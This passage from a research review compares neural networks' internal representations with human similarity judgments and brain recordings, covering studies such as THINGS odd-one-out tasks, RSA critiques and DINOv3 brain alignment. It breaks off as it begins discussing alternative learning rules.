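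Two agents can represent a concept in different forms even if it translates perfectly between them. One agent could store the coin's bias on a smooth scale, with 0.50 next to 0.51, while another stored it in a scrambled code in which neighbouring values had unrelated codes. Each could recover the other's concept exactly, but RSA would show little similarity between their representations. As with the one-unit-per-item network, the difference would affect generalisation, since only the agent with the smooth scale would readily treat a coin of bias 0.51 like one of bias 0.50.

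## Comparisons with human judgments of similarity and meaning

The theory predicts that networks will learn the strongest relations in their data, but it does not predict that people will see the same relations. Researchers have tested whether people do by comparing networks with human judgments, and they now have several million of these judgments.

### Polar bears and ice

In *The representational hierarchy in human and artificial visual systems*, Bracci, Mraz and colleagues (2023) studied the association between animals and the places they live, which nobody had trained a network to learn. They chose 48 photographs, four of each of six animals and six backgrounds. Each animal had a matching background, such as ice for the polar bear, jungle for the gorilla and anemones for the clownfish. The animals appeared against neutral backgrounds, so a polar bear could not resemble ice just because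 its picture contained some. Participants arranged the pictures by how often they see such things together. Bracci and colleagues then used RSA to compare this arrangement with the activity of four image classifiers trained to name the objects in 1.2 million labelled photographs from ImageNet.

The match with human judgments increased from layer to layer and peaked in the final layers, where correlations ranged from 0.43 to 0.57 (converted from the transformed scores in the paper). In all four networks, the activity for an animal was more like the activity for its own habitat than for other habitats. Yet each training photograph had only one label, and the training objective had no term for backgrounds.

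To find out where the effect came from, Bracci and colleagues trained new networks on pictures made by pasting objects such as buses and giraffes onto backgrounds such as deserts and glaciers. When they paired objects and backgrounds at random, the networks learned no association between them (a correlation of 0.01 with the pattern expected if each object resembles its usual background). The correlation rose to 0.20 at 58 per cent co-occurrence, and to 0.31 when each kind of object always had the same background. These pairings were arbitrary, so a network can evidently learn associations that no person has. The architecture, objective and learning rule were the same throughout, so the human-like association in this case came from regularities in the photographs.

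Bracci and colleagues scanned the brains of 19 people and found that the visual cortex kept animals and scenes apart. The link between a polar bear and ice appeared only later, and weakly, in frontal and parietal areas that serve goal-directed behaviour. Image-classifying neural networks separated animals from scenes in their middle layers but mixed them in their final layers. Bracci and colleagues suggest that this mixing is a shortcut, because the background helps identify the object and a classifier gains little by separating the two. Such shortcuts can lead to errors that people rarely make, such as missing a large animal in a living room.

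The networks probably also did better because participants were asked to judge which things occur together. If they had been asked to put similar things together, they would presumably have placed the polar bear nearer the gorilla than the ice, and the final layers would have matched their judgments less well.

### Associations between words

Researchers had found human-like associations in text much earlier. *Word Meaning in Minds and Machines* (Lake and Murphy, 2021) describes a 1997 system, Latent Semantic Analysis, that used the singular value decomposition to compress a table of which words occur in which documents. Its embeddings were good enough to pass part of a test of English for non-native speakers.

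In 2017 Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan compared word embeddings with the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people sort words into pairs of categories. People are quicker when flowers share a response key with pleasant words and insects share one with unpleasant words. In place of response time, the researchers used a word's average cosine similarity to pleasant words minus its average similarity to unpleasant ones. Flowers scored higher than insects, consistent with the human results. But the embeddings also reproduced racial and gender stereotypes, which are much easier to explain as regularities in what people write than as part of an optimal way to organise data about the world.

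### Choosing the odd one out

Most of the recent work uses THINGS, a collection of pictures of 1,854 everyday objects. A participant sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. There is no correct answer. The full set contains 4.70 million responses from 12,340 people, according to *An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models* (2024).

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) used an earlier release of 1.46 million responses in *Human alignment of neural network representations*. For each trio, they found the two pictures whose activity patterns in a network had the highest cosine similarity, and counted the third as the network's odd one out. Random guessing would match people's choices a third of the time. The highest possible score is well below 100 per cent because people disagree with each other. Nearly everyone would remove the candelabra from a cat,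 a dog and a candelabra, but a knife, a table and a candelabra have no obvious odd one out. If 60 per cent of people choose the knife, no system can match more than 60 per cent of the answers to that trio. From repeated responses to 1,000 trios, the researchers estimated that the highest possible score was 67.2 per cent.

Networks that classified ImageNet pictures more accurately were hardly any more human-like, with a correlation of only 0.10 between accuracy and similarity to humans. Architecture and size had little effect, but the objective and the training data mattered more. Networks with the same architecture scored differently when their objectives differed. Some of the networks trained without labels learned to give similar activity to two altered copies of a picture and different activity to different pictures. These matched people better than networks that learned only from the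 matching copies. The same general pattern held in two smaller data sets, in which people arranged pictures on a screen. However, all these networks learned through backpropagation, like the models in the Platonic comparison.

Muttenthaler and colleagues also asked how much of the disagreement came from the weight given to different features. For example, a network might represent objects with two numbers, one for colour (yellow or red) and one for kind (fruit or vehicle). A lemon is (2, 1), a yellow taxi is (2, −1) and a strawberry is (−2, 1). The dot products are 3 for lemon and taxi, −3 for lemon and strawberry, and −5 for taxi and strawberry. The strawberry is therefore the odd one out, whereas most people would probably choose the taxi. Dividing the colour number by four changes the dot products to −0.75, 0.75 and −1.25, which makes the taxi the odd one out. The network already had the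 information needed to make that choice, but gave colour too much weight.

Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a similar linear map to human choices and tested it on objects it had not been fitted to. With this map, the best networks agreed with people 60 to 61.5 per cent of the time. The map also improved the match with the two smaller data sets, so it had captured more than the quirks of one task. Networks trained on pictures with text scored about the same whether they had seen 400 million pictures or 6.6 billion, which suggests that more data of this kind will not close the remaining gap. Animals and food were easier to recover from the networks than sports equipment and objects associated with royalty.

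### Similar choices for different reasons

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) looked for the object properties that explain odd-one-out choices. They derived 20 million such choices from the activity of the second-to-last layer of VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014. They then gave each object a list of non-negative numbers, most of them near zero, that predicted the choices as well as possible. They did this separately for the network and for people, and the lists had 70 numbers, or dimensions, for VGG-16 and 68 for people.

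The two tables of similarities correlated at 0.55, and a few dimensions matched much better, at up to 0.80. Raters who did not know which system a dimension came from classified each one as visual, semantic, mixed or unclear. Most human dimensions were semantic, meaning they concerned what a thing is or is for. The network's were more often visual or mixed, such as "round" or "green and organic". Mahner and colleagues found the same tendency in four other networks, although it was smaller in CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with text.

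Dimensions that looked the same could also differ. One of the network's dimensions seemed to represent animals, but it gave high values to cages and mesh and very low values to some animals. Mahner and colleagues found that people and the network often made the same choice based on different dimensions. These choices count as agreements in an overall similarity score, so the score can be high even when a system responds to different things than people do. The score can also be low when the network has human-like dimensions but weights them differently, as with the lemon and the taxi.

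### Language models and definitions

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave the odd-one-out task to ChatGPT-3.5 as text and to Gemini Pro Vision as pictures. The researchers derived 66 dimensions from 4.7 million of the chatbots' answers, and could interpret most of these dimensions. The dimensions grouped the objects into clusters much like those in human data.

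These dimensions describe the models' answers, not their internal activity. VGG-16 is a reason for caution, because its dimensions also looked interpretable until Mahner and colleagues compared them with human ones object by object. *A flexible behavioral method for measuring human and artificial intelligence alignment* reports that similarity ratings from two newer models, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, closely matched the structure of human ratings, but that variation between individuals was difficult to reproduce.

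In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined how a language model represents concepts internally. They mainly used Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, in a version trained only to predict text. Because single words like "bat" can be ambiguous, they used a reverse dictionary task. The model received some definitions with the matching words, followed by a new definition, and had to supply the word. They took its internal activity for the new definition as its representation of the concept.

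The model found the exact word 80 per cent of the time with one example and 89 per cent with 24. Xu, Zhang and colleagues also tried to mislead it by pairing the test definition with a wrong word in the examples. The model copied the wrong word when it had no other examples, but increasingly gave the right word as they added correct examples of other concepts. This is some evidence that it was working out the concept from its relations to others and not just copying a pairing.

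They compared the representations with several kinds of human judgment:

| Test | Llama 3 70B | FastText word embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity ratings for word pairs (SimLex-999), rank correlation | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| THINGS odd-one-out choices, agreement | 52.4% | 43.5% |
| Sorting THINGS objects into categories, accuracy | 90.6% | 77.9% |

The representations also predicted how people rate things on particular scales, such as the speed of animals. Over 52 combinations of category and scale, the median correlation with human ratings was 0.82. The weakest result was for the age of clothing.

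On the odd-one-out task, Llama was still well below the ceiling of 67.7 per cent, and it did worst where people had relied on colour or texture. So Llama gives too little weight to how things look, while VGG-16 gives too much. Both learned through backpropagation, so this difference is much easier to explain by their training data, which was pictures for VGG-16 and text for Llama.

### Senses, goals and typical birds

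*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared human and model ratings of about 4,400 words. The models' ratings were close to people's for properties such as emotion, less close for sensory properties, and least close for properties related to movement. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), found that GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 and linked the improvement to GPT-4's training on images. The improvement extended to ratings of touch and of how easily a word calls up a mental picture. But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in other ways, so training on images may not explain the whole improvement.

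Xu, Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that people blind from birth learn about colour largely by inference and that their knowledge of it differs markedly from that of sighted people. Blind people's brains presumably use the same learning rule as everyone else's, so missing input can produce this kind of gap without an unusual learning rule.

Lake and Murphy accept that language systems model word similarity fairly well, but they argue more broadly that similarity is only a small part of meaning. People use words to describe what they see, express their goals, follow instructions, understand new combinations such as "apartment dog" and change their beliefs. A table of similarities does none of these things. When someone asks for a butter knife, for example, they have a goal, and the listener has to find the right object.

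Lake and Murphy were writing about systems such as BERT and GPT-2, and some of their examples are now out of date. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), three recent language models described what was in view when given grids of pictures, and all three recognised that one grid consisted mainly of round objects, many of them metallic. However, Lake and Murphy's objection still applies to the evidence from similarity judgments, because a system can pass an odd-one-out test without being able to do anything else with the concepts.

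*Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* tested several older models on which objects go together, such as a ruler and a compass, and on choosing an unfamiliar tool for a job. GPT-4 scored 83 per cent on association and 76 per cent on tool choice. The gap was wider for GPT-3.5, which scored 73 and 59 per cent. This suggests that knowing which objects go together is less helpful when the usual tool is missing.

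Human concepts also stay consistent across tasks. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) used more than one method to estimate how people relate the same 30 items, including asking which of two words is closer in meaning to a third. The methods gave a consistent structure for people, but not for the language models of the time. If a model's similarity judgments depend heavily on how the researcher elicits them, a good score on one task is weak evidence that the model has a stable set of concepts.

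A model may share people's broad categories but structure them differently. Most people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. In *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), Shani and colleagues found that language models formed broad categories much like people's but only weakly reflected such differences in typicality. They suggest that the models compress information more aggressively, while people keep distinctions useful in context. The re-analysis of the Platonic hypothesis pointed to the opposite pattern, but it compared models with each other, not with people.

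### Training on human judgments

If networks already contain much of the right information but weight it differently from people, one remedy is to teach them people's weighting. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025) describes a way to do this on a large scale. The researchers fitted a teacher model to the THINGS judgments, then used it to group ImageNet pictures into meaningful clusters and generate as many artificial similarity judgments as they needed. They then trained other vision models to reproduce the teacher's judgments.

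The teacher agreed with people on 61.7 per cent of held-out trios. The models trained on its judgments improved on the THINGS tests by 21 to 74 per cent relative to their original scores, and also did better on some ordinary machine vision tasks. The table puts the main odd-one-out results on a common scale, where 0 per cent is guessing and 100 per cent is each study's ceiling. The test sets differ somewhat, so small gaps between rows mean little.

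| System | What researchers fitted to human choices | Agreement | Share of the distance from guessing to the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastText word embeddings | Nothing | 43.5% | 30% |
| Llama 3 70B, from definitions | Nothing | 52.4% | 56% |
| Best vision networks in Muttenthaler and colleagues | A linear map | 60–61.5% | 79–83% |
| Teacher model | The teacher's similarities | 61.7% | 85% |
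| List of numbers for each object, with no pictures | Everything | about 64% | about 90% |

The last row comes from a statistical model that Muttenthaler and colleagues used for comparison. It works only for pictures that people have already judged, but it shows how well a fairly simple set of dimensions can account for people's choices.

The gains from the teacher came from a new objective and new data, and backpropagation was enough to make use of them. A low score for an ordinary network is therefore poor evidence that it needs a different learning rule, because it may only need a linear map. More brain-like learning could still bring further gains.

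### Is the likeness inherited?

In a 2015 essay for the online magazine Edge, the philosopher Andy Clark predicted that machines would become more human-like in their concepts as they learned more. His reason, which he called the "big data food chain", was that a machine with broad knowledge of the world would have to get it from the words and pictures people leave online, since no other available source is as large. He added that the prediction did not assume that human ways of thinking are objectively right.

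Clark meant this as an optimistic forecast, since he thought such machines were more likely to share people's enthusiasms than to become villains. But it is also the main objection to using these studies as evidence for Sotala's hypothesis. If human concepts are close to an optimal way of organising the data, a system should arrive at them even from data that no person has shaped. But if Clark is right, the likeness could come entirely from the people who wrote the text and took the pictures.

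The language results are the most likely to reflect human influence on the training data. Llama 3 learned from more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), most of which people presumably wrote, and the stereotypes that Caliskan and colleagues found show that such text conveys human habits as well as facts. Xu, Zhang and colleagues used a version with no later training on human feedback, which rules out one source of human influence, but the text is the larger source. Their results are good evidence that predicting text is enough to acquire many human-like concepts but, like the word counts, don't show that those concepts are natural.

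The objection applies almost as strongly to image classifiers, because people chose the categories and attached the labels. After the linear map, the networks that matched people best had learned from pictures with text or from a very large labelled collection. This is what we would expect if networks inherit their similarity to people from the training data, but these networks had also seen many more pictures, so the quantity of data could equally explain the result. One result fits the objection less well. The EcoSet data set was designed to bring networks closer to human perception, yet Muttenthaler and colleagues found that networks trained on it matched human judgments less well than those trained on ImageNet. Choosing categories with people in mind is apparently not enough to bring a network's judgments closer to theirs.

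The objection applies only in part to networks that learn without labels, since nobody has labelled a photograph of a dog as "dog". But a person took the photograph, usually with the dog in the middle, and an engineer decided which alterations to a picture should not change the network's representation of it. Networks trained on images that are not centred on human life provide a better test, and researchers have compared some of these networks with brain recordings.

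The association between polar bears and ice comes partly from the world and partly from the dataset. Polar bears do live on ice, and any sufficiently observant system could discover this, but how often ImageNet shows them there also depends on which pictures photographers take. The experiment with pasted backgrounds showed that a network will learn whatever pairing it is given, so the human-like result reflects natural associations only to the extent that the training pictures do.

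The human side of the comparison has a similar bias, because THINGS contains only objects that have an English name. If a network divided the world very differently, a test built from these objects might show little of the difference.

People inherit many of their concepts too. Lake and Murphy describe a child who calls a goat a cow. An adult's correction introduces the word "goat", which prompts the child to notice the differences and form a new concept. Without the correction, the child might have kept treating goats as a kind of cow. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) note, in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, that people can acquire concepts from language alone. A network's concepts are therefore no less human-like for being inherited, although inheritance does weaken the inference that they are natural or optimal.

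On the question of the learning mechanism, the objection partly supports ordinary machine learning. If human data contain human concepts, then backpropagation has extracted many of them without resembling the brain's procedure. But the more the data contribute to a match with human judgments, the less we can infer from that match about the learning rule.

Inheritance cannot easily explain the remaining differences, because VGG-16 learned from human labels and still relied on appearance more than people do. Its training objective is an obvious possible cause, since it rewards any visual feature that predicts the label, even if the feature has little to do with what the object is. The learning rule is another possible cause, but none of these studies varied it.

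## Comparisons with brain recordings

When people pick the odd one out of three objects, researchers see only their final choice. Recordings from the visual cortex also capture earlier stages of processing, so researchers can examine which layer of a network best matches which area of the brain. The first comparisons used networks that categorised objects well. Their layout was partly based on the early visual areas, but nobody had designed them to reproduce brain activity.

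### The first matches

*Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (Yamins, Hong and colleagues, 2014) compared many multilayer networks with the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of monkeys, the last stage of the brain's pathway for recognising objects. Networks that were better at categorising objects also predicted the responses of IT neurons better. The final layer of a network chosen for its accuracy alone predicted IT responses well, and its middle layers predicted responses in V4, an intermediate visual area.

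In the same year, Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte used RSA to compare a range of models with human and monkey IT. A network trained on labelled photographs came closest, while models that had learned without labels did worse. The best correlations with the human data exceeded the noise ceiling. But the ceiling was only about 0.15 to 0.2, as Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam (2021) point out in *Limits to visual representational correspondence*, and noisier recordings lower the ceiling, which makes it easier to reach.

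Both studies suggested that learning to categorise objects is what makes a network brain-like, and the first also suggested that better classifiers would be more brain-like. Later evidence doesn't support either idea very well.

### Nine architectures

*Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well* (Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2021) compared nine convolutional networks with activity in the human inferior temporal (IT) cortex. The study used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen, to scan 24 people as they looked at 62 pictures of faces, objects and places. The networks had between 8 and 201 layers and were trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The study also tested copies of the networks with random weights.

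Storrs and colleagues scored each network with and without a fit to the brain data. For the fit, they reduced each layer to its 100 main features and weighted each feature, using different people and pictures from those in the test. The table gives the average share of the explainable variance that the networks accounted for. In every case, they also fitted how much each layer should count.

| | Features as they stood | Features reweighted |
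|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 12% | 21% |
| Trained weights | about 20% | 48% |

Training and reweighting each help modestly, but together they quadruple the score. Training evidently gives a network many of the features that matter in IT, but in the wrong proportions, as with the network that gave too much weight to the colour of a lemon.

After reweighting, the nine networks differed no more than individual people do. Neither depth nor accuracy predicted which network would match best, although their error rates on ImageNet ranged from 5 to 21 per cent. The networks could also match V1, the primary visual cortex, if the fit gave more weight to their earlier layers.

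This is fairly good evidence that the details of the architecture matter little within this family. It doesn't show that any architecture would work, since all nine networks pass pictures through a stack of small local filters. A flexible fit can also hide differences between networks. Before reweighting, 8 of the 36 pairs differed by more than people do.

### Learning without labels

In *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation*, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) trained a network on ImageNet pictures without their labels. The network received five altered versions of each picture, for example cropped or recoloured. It learned to respond similarly to all five and differently to the 4,096 pictures it had processed most recently.

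This objective doesn't refer to categories, but the network still placed pictures of the same kind of object close together. Konkle and Alvarez guessed each picture's label, out of 1,000, from its nearest neighbours and were right 37 per cent of the time. The same method was right 59 per cent of the time for a network with the same architecture trained with labels, and 3.5 per cent for an untrained one.

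The network trained with labels was clearly better at categories, but it was no better at matching the brain. Konkle and Alvarez tested both on two sets of fMRI recordings, using a method that combines an encoding model with RSA. These are the shares of explainable variance, from the earliest visual areas to the front of the object-recognition pathway:

| Pictures | Training | Early areas | Middle areas | Front areas |
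|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 items in 5 orientations | No labels | 88% | 84% | 94% |
| 8 items in 5 orientations | Labels | 82% | 91% | 87% |
| 72 everyday objects | No labels | 74% | 47% | 32% |
| 72 everyday objects | Labels | 65% | 41% | 28% |

The choice of test pictures made far more difference than the labels did. The second set of recordings shows that both networks lack most of the finer distinctions between everyday objects, although the first set alone would suggest that they had almost fully captured the visual cortex.

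Konkle and Alvarez tried to close this gap with newer label-free networks that were much better at recognising objects, and with one trained on video from cameras worn by babies, but neither helped. Training on scenes, or on a mixture of objects, faces and places, also changed little. Only a network trained purely on faces did clearly worse, mainly on the first set of recordings.

The label-free models of 2014 may have done worse because their objectives were less suitable. Konkle and Alvarez describe a study of monkeys in which networks that learned to tell pictures apart without labels matched the brain as well as networks trained with labels. Networks that learned to colour in pictures or predict the next frame of a video did worse.

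*Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex* extends the result to the brain areas that respond most to faces and to scenes. In networks trained without labels, units with the same preferences reproduced most of the effects known from those areas.

### Everyday photographs, satellite images and cells

If a network can match the brain without labels, then people's labels can't be the only source of the similarity, but some of it could still come from how people take photographs. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues, 2025) included networks trained on pictures that nobody had framed around everyday objects. It used DINOv3, which is trained without labels and also appears in the group's 2026 study of backpropagation. During training, two copies of the network receive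 different views of a picture, and one learns to match the other's output.

Earlier comparisons mostly used ready-made networks that differed in several respects at once. Raugel and colleagues trained eight versions of DINOv3 from scratch so that they could vary one factor at a time. Five versions ranged from 21 million to about 7 billion weights and learned from 1.7 billion pictures from Instagram, street views and ImageNet. The other three shared the same architecture, with 300 million weights, and each learned from 10 million pictures of a different kind: everyday photographs, satellite images or microscope images of cells.

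The researchers compared these networks with two kinds of brain recording. The fMRI data, from eight people who each viewed 10,000 scenes, show where in the brain activity occurs. Magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields, shows when it occurs. The MEG data came from four people who viewed 22,500 pictures.

Raugel and colleagues computed an ordinary encoding score and two measures of order. The spatial score is the correlation between a brain area's distance from V1 and the depth of the layer that best predicts its activity. The temporal score is the correlation between a layer's depth and the time when it best predicts the MEG signal. If both are high, the network's early layers match the early stages of vision and its late layers the later stages.

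**Amount of training.** Before training, the largest network had an average encoding score of 0.03 in the fMRI data, about a third of the 0.09 it reached after training. At the best voxel, the trained network scored 0.45.

Training brought the order of the layers into line with the order of processing in the brain. The spatial and temporal scores were negative at first, because the deepest layers of the random network best predicted the earliest responses. With training, they rose to 0.40 and 0.96 respectively (the paper also gives 0.84 for the temporal score). *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* reports a similar result in monkeys. V4 generally matched a later layer than V1 did, but not in an untrained network or in networks trained on certain tasks, such as finding edges.

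Good predictions do not require a matching order, however. In *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023) trained networks directly on brain activity from V1 to V4. A network with a separate branch for each area predicted the activity accurately without learning a hierarchy.

In DINOv3, each of the three scores reached half its final value within the first 4 per cent of training. The network matched V1 and neighbouring areas early in training and the prefrontal cortex much later. It also took less training to match the brain's responses in the first 200 milliseconds than those after a second and a half. The areas it matched last are those that expand most between infancy and adulthood, and they also have thicker cortex, slower activity and less myelin, the insulation that speeds up nerve signals.

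Raugel and colleagues suggest that training may follow some of the same path as the development of the cortex. However, the cortical properties in their correlations tend to change together from the back of the brain to the front, so the correlations are not independent evidence. The recordings also came only from adults.

**Size.** Larger networks matched the brain better, but not by much. The average fMRI encoding score rose from 0.096 for the network with 21 million weights to 0.107 for one with 1.1 billion. A fiftyfold increase in size thus raised the score by about a tenth, mostly in prefrontal areas. The spatial and temporal scores also tended to rise, though less consistently. (Oddly, even the smallest network's score is above the 0.09 given for the largest one, presumably because the two analyses averaged over different voxels.)

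Training improved all three scores whether the pictures showed everyday scenes, land seen from above or cells. Everyday photographs gave the best results on every measure, even in V1.

The result for pictures of cells is the most surprising, because they contain no objects that the people in the scanner would have seen in daily life. Raugel and colleagues think that simple visual statistics common to many environments are enough to produce the early stages of a brain-like representation. The result is good evidence that the likeness does not come entirely from people's choice of pictures.

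The advantage of training on everyday photographs is harder to interpret. A network may need experience like ours to develop representations like ours, or the comparison may have favoured the network trained on everyday photographs because the brain experiments used them too. The other two networks had to process images quite unlike any in their training, and might have done better if people in the scanner had looked at satellite images. Konkle and Alvarez's study found that training images had only a small effect, but it can't show which explanation is right because all its networks learned from fairly ordinary photographs.

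None of the three factors is the learning rule, and comparing different learning rules with fMRI requires a separate kind of experiment.

### Language models and the order of sentences

Researchers have reported even closer matches for language. *The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) compared 43 language models with brain recordings from people reading or listening to language. In one set of fMRI data, the best models predicted nearly all of the explainable variance. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to predict the brain recordings better. Some untrained models also predicted the recordings surprisingly well.

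Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) re-examined these data in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* and found a problem with how the original analysis had divided them. Participants read short passages, and the analysis used some sentences from a passage for fitting and others for testing. Since fMRI signals change slowly, sentences read one after another produce similar activity whatever they mean. A feature that recorded only which sentences were close together in time predicted brain activity better than the language models did.

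They then kept neighbouring sentences together when dividing the data. With this change, the scores of untrained models reflected only sentence length and position in the passage. The scores of trained models came largely from those two features and ordinary word embeddings, and context added a little more. The group developed the critique in a 2025 paper, *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains Emerge From Fragile Methods and Overlooked Confounds*.

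The critique still leaves some match between language models and the brain. If word embeddings predict brain activity, the brain's response to a sentence reflects some of the relations between words that co-occurrence counts capture. But these embeddings ignore word order, so most of the measured match isn't evidence that people and language models process sentences in the same way.

### Where the match runs out

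Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam wanted a harder test for vision, so they compared 14 convolutional networks with fMRI data from three experiments with more reliable signals. The pictures showed up to eight kinds of real object, such as cats, chairs and faces, and nine kinds of artificial three-dimensional shape with no name or use.

For real objects, a few networks fully captured the similarities in the early visual areas. None did so in the higher areas, where the best network captured about 60 per cent of the explainable variance. Brains and networks both separated animals from lifeless objects, but they arranged the categories within those groups differently. For example, faces and bodies were far apart in the brain but close together in the networks' later layers.

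No network fully captured how even the earliest visual areas represented artificial shapes. The higher areas seemed to group these shapes by both their parts and their overall form, while the networks relied mainly on the parts. A network with feedback connections, modelled more closely on the monkey visual system, did no better than the rest. Training on pictures whose textures had been replaced by the styles of paintings didn't help either.

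One objection to Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam's study is that they didn't reweight the networks' features, a step that helped greatly in the study by Storrs and colleagues. They accept that reweighting is promising in principle, but they had too few pictures to try it. They doubt it would be enough, because the early layers already had the right proportions for real objects and still failed on artificial ones.

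Konkle and Alvarez's results support Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam's to some extent. Konkle and Alvarez reweighted features and had fairly reliable recordings, yet their networks left about 70 per cent of the explainable variance for everyday objects unexplained in the front areas. However, two of Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam's experiments had only six participants each, and eight kinds of object make only 28 pairs, so although the shortfall is real, its exact size is uncertain.

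*Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) found that as networks became more accurate on ImageNet, they became worse at predicting neurons in monkey IT. Yamins and colleagues had found the opposite trend among the weaker networks of 2014. Maps of the neurons' responses suggest this is because more accurate networks rely increasingly on parts of the picture that IT does not respond to.

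This need not contradict the finding that larger versions of DINOv3 match the brain slightly better. Raugel and colleagues compared networks of different sizes within one family trained without labels, and measured whole areas of the human brain, while Linsley and colleagues compared many networks by their accuracy at naming objects. Storrs and colleagues, and Konkle and Alvarez, found no clear trend. These results suggest that accuracy and likeness to the brain increased together only while networks were poor at recognising objects.

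Linsley and colleagues also found that they could avoid this problem by adding a term to the objective that rewards a network for relying on the same parts of a picture as people do. Networks trained this way could become more accurate without becoming worse at predicting IT. As with the odd-one-out judgments, this involved changing the objective but not the learning rule.

### Matching for the wrong reasons

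Even a high score can mislead if two systems respond to different properties of the same pictures. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe one system that registers only how shiny things are and another that registers only their shape. A balloon and a light bulb are alike in both respects, and a dog differs from them in both, so RSA would rate the two systems as very similar. Adding a glass dog would reveal the difference, because the first system would group it with the light bulb and the second with the dog.

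Shininess and shape vary together in the original pictures. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) can find a match between two properties if the distances between items are similar for both, even if the properties are unrelated.

Dujmović and colleagues took pictures that other researchers had shown to monkeys and added a small patch to each one, in a position that depended on the object's category. Categories that produced similar activity in the monkeys' IT cortex had patches close together. Networks trained on these pictures learned to use only the patch, and without it they could do little better than guess. Yet when the patches were present, these networks matched monkey IT as well as an ordinary network trained on natural photographs did, even though the monkeys had never seen the patches.

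Dujmović and colleagues used the monkeys' data to place the patches, which could have built in the match. They therefore ran another experiment, with pictures that many studies have used, and placed the confound (a single pixel) without any brain data. They relied only on the ordinary hierarchy of categories, so the pixels for animate things were close together, and within that group the pixels for faces were closer to each other than to those for bodies. The resulting networks matched human IT as well as normally trained networks did. The match was much weaker when each category's pixel was in a random place.

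This makes the objection much more serious, because many real properties follow the same hierarchy. Cats and dogs resemble each other in colour, texture and outline, and differ from ships in all three. A network could use texture where the brain uses shape and still get a high score. Tests with artificial shapes like Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam's, which had similar textures but different overall forms, can reveal this difference.

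Dujmović and colleagues concede that they have not shown that such confounds explain any published result. They also think RSA works well for testing a specific hypothesis, such as whether brightness explains the activity in a brain area. A defender of these comparisons can add that the patch networks are easy to detect, since their scores collapse on unaltered pictures. A match that holds across many different sets of pictures is much harder to explain as a confound, but the scores of the networks in these studies often depend heavily on which pictures are used.

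Another reply is philosophical. Piantadosi and colleagues argue that a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. If so, two systems with the same table of similarities do have the same representations, whatever features produced them. Dujmović and colleagues answer that even on this view, the similarity depends on which pictures the researcher uses. They add that neuroscientists want to know whether the brain recognises an object by its shape or its surface, which this view leaves out.

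### From prediction to mechanism

Guest and Martin (2023) argue in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* that researchers often commit the fallacy of affirming the consequent. These researchers assume that if a network works like the brain, it will predict brain activity. When a network does predict brain activity, they conclude that it works like the brain. But a network could predict brain activity and still work differently, just as a digital clock predicts the positions of the hands on a mechanical clock almost perfectly, although it contains no gears.

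Defenders can correctly reply that science rarely offers proof, and that a successful prediction can still make a hypothesis more probable. How much more probable depends on how likely the same success would be if the hypothesis were false. Suppose a shared mechanism starts with a probability of 50 per cent and would produce a high score 90 per cent of the time. If different mechanisms would produce a high score only 10 per cent of the time, seeing one raises the probability of a shared mechanism to 90 per cent. If they would do so 80 per cent of the time, the probability rises only to 53 per cent.

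These figures are invented, but the real situation seems closer to the second case. Nine architectures matched human IT about equally well. Networks with and without a hierarchy predicted V1 to V4, and networks that used a single pixel matched as well as normal ones. High scores are evidently easy to get in several ways, so they are weak evidence about mechanism.

Some defenders never claimed that networks and brains share a mechanism. Kriegeskorte wrote that networks may use learning algorithms unlike the brain's and still learn internal representations highly similar to those in IT. Dujmović and colleagues quote him as an example of the inference they reject. Konkle and Alvarez say that their networks are not direct models of the brain, and treat them as demonstrations that a system can learn certain representations from pictures without labels or built-in categories.

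Guest and Martin's objection is much weaker against these claims and Sotala's hypothesis, all of which allow the brain and the machine to learn in entirely different ways. Confounds are a bigger problem for them, because a network that responds to texture where the brain responds to shape does not have the brain's representation, however it learned.

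## Experiments that change only the learning rule

The most direct way to find out how much the learning rule matters is to train the same architecture on the same data with a different rule. These experiments are small, and it is hard to change the rule without changing anything else.

### How the alternatives change a connection

The small network from the first section shows how the rules differ. Its input $x$ is 1, its hidden units have activities of 0.5 and 1, and its output weights $W_2$ are 2 and −1. Its output is 0 but should be 1, so the error $e$ is 1. Backpropagation changes the weights into the hidden layer, $W_1$, in proportion to $W_2^Te\,x^T$, which here gives 2 and −1.

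Feedback alignment, which Lillicrap and colleagues proposed in 2016, replaces $W_2^T$ with a matrix $B$ of random numbers that never change:

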